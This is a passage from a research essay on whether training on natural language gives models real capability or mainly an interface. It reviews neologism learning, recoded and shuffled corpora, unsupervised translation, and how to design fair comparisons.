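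A model's own training on language therefore looks like a large advantage for this kind of tool, but not a strict requirement. The language also doesn't have to be readable to people. If copies of the network used a secret code for every token, they would write their explanations in that code, and people could translate them with the code book.

Researchers can also study systems without language, as the work on AlphaZero's chess concepts showed, but they have no quick way to question them. A model that speaks English gives researchers an easy source of hypotheses to test, though its internal workings are no simpler for it, as the way Claude adds numbers shows.

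### Concepts without a word

All these methods assume that English has words for what the model represents. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) doubt this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They point to a move by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it, if there was one. Even where a model's concept resembles a human one, such as whether a review is positive, using the same word for both may hide differences between them.

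They accept that a long enough description might express any concept in existing words, but think it would be too clumsy to use. People without the word "house" could describe a house every time, but would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. They also reject the idea that larger models will come to share our concepts automatically, because a system that outperforms people must know things that people don't.

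Their solution is to invent words and teach them to the model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They added a row for the new word to the model's embedding table and trained only that row. The training data paired requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, with answers that had a particular property, such as being one sentence long. The word could then be used in any request.

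The researchers also asked the model what each new word meant, though it had never seen a definition. To check the reply, they put the model's own description into the request in place of the word. They scored both by how far they moved the model from its usual answers toward the training examples:

share of gap closed = (result − usual) / (examples − usual)

| Property of the answers | New word | Model's own description | Best single-word synonym |
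|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

The model could usually describe a new word well enough to reproduce its effect. The exception was "like". The model learned to use it as often as the examples did, but could not explain that this frequency was the point. So a model can follow a concept that it describes badly, and testing the description is a good way to detect this.

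An effective description can still mislead people. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of an invented word meaning "single-sentence", its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the examples. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models treated "lack" as a request to be brief, which no English speaker would guess. A model can evidently read and write human words without using them as people do.

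The properties in the table were all easy for people to define, so these experiments mostly show people teaching concepts to a model. It is harder for a model to teach its concepts to people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a word for a model's own concept of a good answer, and the later study trained one for answers that a stronger Gemini model considers more probable. People can use such a word in a request and study the results, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They expect people to learn only concepts just beyond what they already know. Names would have helped the grandmasters discuss AlphaZero's concepts, but they would still have needed the puzzles to learn them.

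## Which experiments would separate the two contributions?

Most experiments so far vary either a model's training data or how people test it. Researchers have trained models on brackets instead of text and then measured how well the models predict English, or they have given wordless tasks to models all trained on text. To separate a capability gain from an interface gain, researchers need to vary both the training data and the test in one experiment.

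Researchers also need to train new models for this experiment, because existing models that learned from more text usually differ in size and age too. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about single tasks. Tasks in a large text corpus are hard to tell apart, and practice on one can help with another, so a correlation between the amount of data relevant to a task and a model's score on it may have other causes. The study therefore uses artificial languages, in which researchers can control the amount of relevant data.

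### Two models and two tests

In the basic design, researchers train two networks with the same total computation, one on natural language and the other on different data, such as DNA, game records or cellular automata. They write each test problem both in English and in its native format, such as a grid for a maze. They also train both networks briefly on each format, because a network not trained on any English would score close to zero on the English version.

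These scores are invented:

| Training | Test in English | Native test |
|---|---|---|
| With natural language | 72 | 60 |
| Without natural language | 40 | 50 |
| Difference | 32 | 10 |

The capability gain is the difference on the native test, and the interface gain is the further difference that appears only in English:

capability gain = 60 − 50 = 10

interface gain = (72 − 40) − (60 − 50) = 22

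A researcher who gave only the English test would credit text with 32 points of skill, more than three times the capability gain.

This arithmetic assumes that the practice teaches only the format and, more importantly, that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on the other. The second assumption is doubtful even for the invented scores. The text-trained network does better in English than in the native grid format, even though it could also misunderstand the English question. Either the English wording contains hints or the grid adds its own difficulty.

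The choice of scale can change the sign of the interface gain. Suppose a model trained on text scores 80 in English and 40 in its native format, while a model trained without text scores 60 and 25. Training on text adds 20 points in English and 15 in the native format, so the interface gain is 5 points. But it multiplies the score by 1.33 in English and by 1.6 in the native format, so on a ratio scale it helps less in English. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. They could also adjust the problems until a solver fluent in both formats scores the same on each. The capability gain is less sensitive to the choice of scale because it compares two scores on the same test.

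Small changes of format have reversed results. The models in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) seemed to lose 3.0 points on common sense after fine-tuning, with a loss in all 12 fine-tuned versions. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions but accepted only a letter as the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The letter format was no use for logic, where it pushed the original model's score below chance. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) also finds that the better format depends on the task. Models score higher on academic questions when they choose a labeled option, and higher on everyday situations when the test measures which continuation they assign a higher probability.

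Testing a model in a native format can also hide its skill. In *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems to be proved formally, models reasoned correctly in informal language on a single attempt far more often than they produced a correct formal proof in 64 attempts. A test that counted only the formal proofs would greatly underestimate the models' mathematical ability.

Researchers have already built some suitable pairs of tests. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives arithmetic and logic problems both in symbols and in spelled-out English. *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a problem both as the equation x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6 and as a story about a man who rides a bus out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3. The story is a poor match for the equation because turning it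 into the equation takes mathematical skill. Spelled-out sums come closer to changing only the interface. Both studies tested language models, so separating the two contributions would still require running the tests on a comparable network trained without language.

### More practice with the format

Researchers can check the result by giving both networks more and more data for learning the test format. This is the adapter test. An interface gain should disappear as the network without language learns to read the questions, whereas a capability gain should persist. In another invented example, the gap on the English test shrinks to the size of the gap on the native test:

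| Practice examples | With natural language | Without natural language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72 | 40 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 73 | 56 | 17 |
| 10 million | 74 | 64 | 10 |

The problems must be hard enough that neither network gets close to a perfect score, because the gap between them would close if both did. The practice can be a prompt, training examples or extra weights, and researchers could compare these by their length in bits, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did.

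The test fails when the practice data teach the skill being tested. Ten million solved mazes, described in English, would teach a network both to read about mazes and to solve them. The gap could then fall to zero even if training on text had taught a real skill.

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained networks on sentences with the words in random order, then fine-tuned them on ordinary sentences for each test. The networks did surprisingly well. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too, scores dropped noticeably on six of the eight datasets, so the networks had evidently learned about word order from the fine-tuning data.

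Researchers can avoid teaching the tested skill along with the format by using unrelated practice problems, such as easy sums instead of mazes. They can also give the same practice to a network with random weights. If that network catches up with the language-trained one, the practice data are enough to teach the skill.

Too little practice causes the opposite error. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments with a network trained only on error-free solutions to math problems. Training a small set of extra weights (an adapter) could not teach it to correct errors, and training all its weights worked only if it lasted about as long as pretraining. So if a small adapter closes a gap, it probably hasn't created a difficult new skill. But reading English well may be such a skill, so a gap that persists on the English test could still be an interface gain, and the native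 test is still necessary.

### Removing one part of the text at a time

The basic design measures only how much the text contributes. To find out which part of the text matters, researchers can train more networks on altered versions of the corpus.

A relabelled corpus replaces every token with a fixed code. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) describes a method that replaces each piece of a word with its own random string. Sentences keep their grammar and meaning, but a word's form no longer gives any clue to what it means.

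Shuffling the words within each sentence removes most of the grammar but keeps the same words in it, so a network can still learn that "Lima" and "Peru" are related.

To scramble facts, researchers would have to draw new name swaps for every document, so that each document is internally consistent but no fact holds across the corpus. If "Lima" and "Paris" traded places throughout the corpus, the network would still learn everything about the capital of France, but under the name "Lima".

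The last alternative is to replace the text entirely with data such as DNA or automata. The table shows the expected scores on the native test, compared with those of a network trained on ordinary text:

| Training data | What is missing | If text supplies skill of its own | If text is mainly an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled text | Readability | Same | Same |
| Shuffled sentences | Most word order | Lower | Lower, because there is less structure to learn |
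| Scrambled facts | Most recorded knowledge | Lower where facts help | Same |
| Non-linguistic data | Words, facts and human concepts | Lower on many kinds of task | Same or higher |

Relabelling can't show which answer is right, but it is a useful check, because if it lowers the native score, something has gone wrong, perhaps because the code broke words into awkward fragments. The non-linguistic data give the clearest test. If they lower the score, scrambling the facts helps to show why. A network that does equally well without reliable facts must have gained its advantage from something else in the text, such as its structure.

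### Experiments with recoded text

In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) created a language called Fake-English by shifting the number that represents each character in English Wikipedia, so that it shared no characters with English. They then pretrained BERT, a network that learns by filling in missing words, on both languages without giving it a dictionary. After they fine-tuned it in Fake-English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in English, so almost all of the skill carried over.

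Structure mattered much more than shared characters. A model pretrained on Fake-English and Spanish had 70.9% accuracy in Spanish. Accuracy fell to 62.5% when the researchers randomly swapped words in both languages during pretraining, and to 35.4% when they replaced the Spanish with random words at their usual frequencies. Guessing would give about 33%. But the test was always in a human language or a copy of one, so these experiments don't show how recoding affects a skill that doesn't involve words.

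A network doesn't automatically transfer a skill from one code to another. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained networks on two copies of English with separate vocabularies. A network trained on equal amounts of both copies had a perplexity of 26.1 on each. A network trained on only one copy, with half as much text, did better, at 25.3, so the mixed network had apparently learned much of English separately for each copy.

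With a 90/10 split, training on the more common copy did help the network with the rarer one. Its perplexity on the rarer copy was 32.8, against 48.4 for a network trained on that small amount of text alone. The proportions could therefore affect the result if researchers mix some plain English into a relabelled corpus, so it would be cleaner to train on the relabelled text alone and add plain English afterward.

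Relabelling also has a practical use in protecting privacy. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a system in which a customer replaces the tokens before sending them to a server. The server runs a model whose weights have been changed to match, so it can compute the right answer without access to the token mapping.

The models that Huang and colleagues trained without fixed symbol meanings were worse than ordinary ones at predicting text, but much better at a task without words. In this task, a model saw a list of pairs, such as A→2 and C→4, and had to complete "C→". With a 32,000-token vocabulary, the model without fixed meanings got 92.1% right and an ordinary one got 21.5%. The two models would have ranked in opposite orders on an English test and a native test. The model without fixed meanings did better on the pairs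 partly because its symbols kept changing meaning during training, which gave it constant practice at this kind of task.

*To See the Unseen* (2026) extends the idea, finding that random embeddings can help a network reason about symbols it has not seen before. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) and *Rashid* apply codes only when testing a model that has already learned ordinary text. *ICL CIPHERS* uses them to measure how well models learn from examples, and *Rashid* uses them to imitate an unfamiliar language. These two experiments test how models adapt to a code, so they don't show what the models gained from their training text.

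### Experiments with shuffled text

Sinha and colleagues ran the best-known test of word order. After ordinary fine-tuning, a network pretrained on shuffled sentences scored 3.3 points lower on average than one pretrained on normal text. A network pretrained on random words at their usual frequencies scored 18 points lower. So most of the benefit came from learning which words occur together.

Shuffling hurt performance on grammar far more. Without fine-tuning, the normal network chose the right verb form 91% of the time, even with a distracting noun nearby. The network trained on shuffled sentences was right 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

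In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022), Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues found that shuffling had left clues to the original order. The pieces of a long word stayed together, and words in short sentences often stayed next to each other by chance. On tasks that depend more on context, the normal and shuffled networks differed by 8.1 points on average. One such task is working out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him."

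Even perfect shuffling may remove less information than it seems to. According to *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), a trained language model can often work out a sentence's order from its words alone. Shuffling also preserves facts fairly well. In *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024), networks trained on normal text and those trained on shuffled text differed only slightly on analogies about the world, with each sometimes ahead.

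The effect is very different when a model is trained on normal text and only tested on scrambled sentences. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), full scrambling cut accuracy at filling in missing words by more than 90% in five languages. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), however, models could find the answer to a competition problem in a chain of thought with its words shuffled with 62% to 90% accuracy, which fell below 3% when random words replaced the original ones. Finding an answer in finished reasoning is much easier than producing the reasoning, so this result doesn't show that word order is unimportant for learning to reason.

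*Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) comes closest to combining shuffled training data with a native test. Networks first trained on one of five artificial symbol tasks, then learned to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. For all five tasks, shuffling the symbols removed all the benefit of the first phase. The order of the data therefore mattered for a skill that doesn't involve words, but the data weren't language. Repeating the test with ordinary and shuffled text would show whether word order matters in the same way.

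### Could developers add language later?

If text is mainly an interface, developers should be able to train a system without text and then connect it to English with fairly little extra training. Research on translation without paired examples gives some idea of how much training this would take.

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with three Welsh sentences about which animals eat which. "Bwytaodd" appears in all three, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks", so it probably means "shark". The other names follow from their connections to sharks.

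In their model, each language describes a network of concepts. With high probability, the share of sentences that the best-fitting translator gets wrong is at most a constant times

log n / (α² d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

- n is the number of concepts in the known language, and r is the number in the unknown one.
- d is the average number of connections per concept.
- α measures how far the two languages agree about these connections, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely.
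- m is the number of sentences in the unknown language.

More sentences reduce only the second term. Doubling the number of connections halves the first term, and halving the agreement quadruples it. A richer language can therefore be easier to translate if it has enough in common with the known one.

Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that a translator can be much smaller than a language model, because it doesn't have to store facts such as that calves nurse from their mothers. But their method requires some way to judge which English translations are plausible, and they suggest using a language model for that. The small translator would then depend on a model already trained on a great deal of text. Their result also bounds only the amount of data needed, and the computing time could be enormous.

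Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between the vectors that different models use to represent whole passages of text. They trained a translator on vectors that two models had produced from different passages. It learned to convert the first model's vectors into ones that resembled the second's and that roughly matched the originals when translated back.

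For one pair of models, the translator matched 92% of passages to the right vector among 8,192 when it had a million examples from each model. With only 50,000 from the first model, it matched 81%, but with 10,000 it matched 1%. These are small amounts of data by the standards of pretraining. However, these models had all learned from text, and the results were much weaker with CLIP, which learned partly from images. Success rates with CLIP ranged from almost zero to 72%, depending on the other model and the direction of translation.

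A harder case is a code that people had no part in creating. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents to play a guessing game. One agent saw a photograph and sent a message of six symbols, and the other had to pick that photograph out of ten. Using the codes they invented, the agents succeeded 71% to 80% of the time. The researchers then trained a translator on these messages and a separate collection of English captions, with no messages paired to captions.

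The translations usually named the main objects, such as a giraffe, but lost the details. They scored between 6 and 9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions, while translations of random messages scored 0.07. Different training runs produced different codes, so a developer might need a new translator for each system.

These results suggest that adding a rough interface can take little effort when a system represents things that people also write about. The photographs and captions in Levy and colleagues' experiment covered the same kinds of scenes. An AlphaZero concept that no player has named overlaps much less with what people write about, and nobody tried to translate anything similar in these experiments.

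### Making the comparison fair

Unequal tuning could make training on natural language look more useful than it is. Researchers who know how to train language models well might use the same settings for DNA or automata, where those settings work badly. Stern and colleagues found that, with training limited to 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, the best network size ranged from 438 million to 561 million parameters depending on the data. A fair comparison would search equally thoroughly for the best settings, including network size, for each kind of data.

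A better random initialization of the weights removed the apparent benefit of training on automata. Researchers should therefore also try several initializations for each kind of data, compare the best results, and repeat the runs with different random seeds.

Human knowledge can also enter supposedly wordless data through labels. The agents in Levy and colleagues' guessing game used a vision network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into named categories. The network was not trained on sentences, but it had learned which differences people consider worth naming. Researchers could avoid this by using raw recordings, or estimate its effect by training another network on the same data with the labels shuffled. Web text also contains material that isn't natural language, such as chess moves and tables of numbers, so researchers should remove it or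 add the same amount to the wordless data.

The choice of test problems may be the hardest source of bias to avoid. People choose problems they can describe, and they have often written about those problems or similar ones. That favors a network trained on text even when the test contains no words. One remedy is to have a program choose the rules at random, as in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025). On one of its tasks, completing sequences, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 73.8%, while a simple program that counted which symbol usually followed the previous five scored 91.7%. Newer models may do much better, but the result shows that rankings can be very different on problems that nobody selected for being easy to describe. Few people need random problems solved, however, so a fair test would also include problems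 people chose and report the two sets of scores separately.
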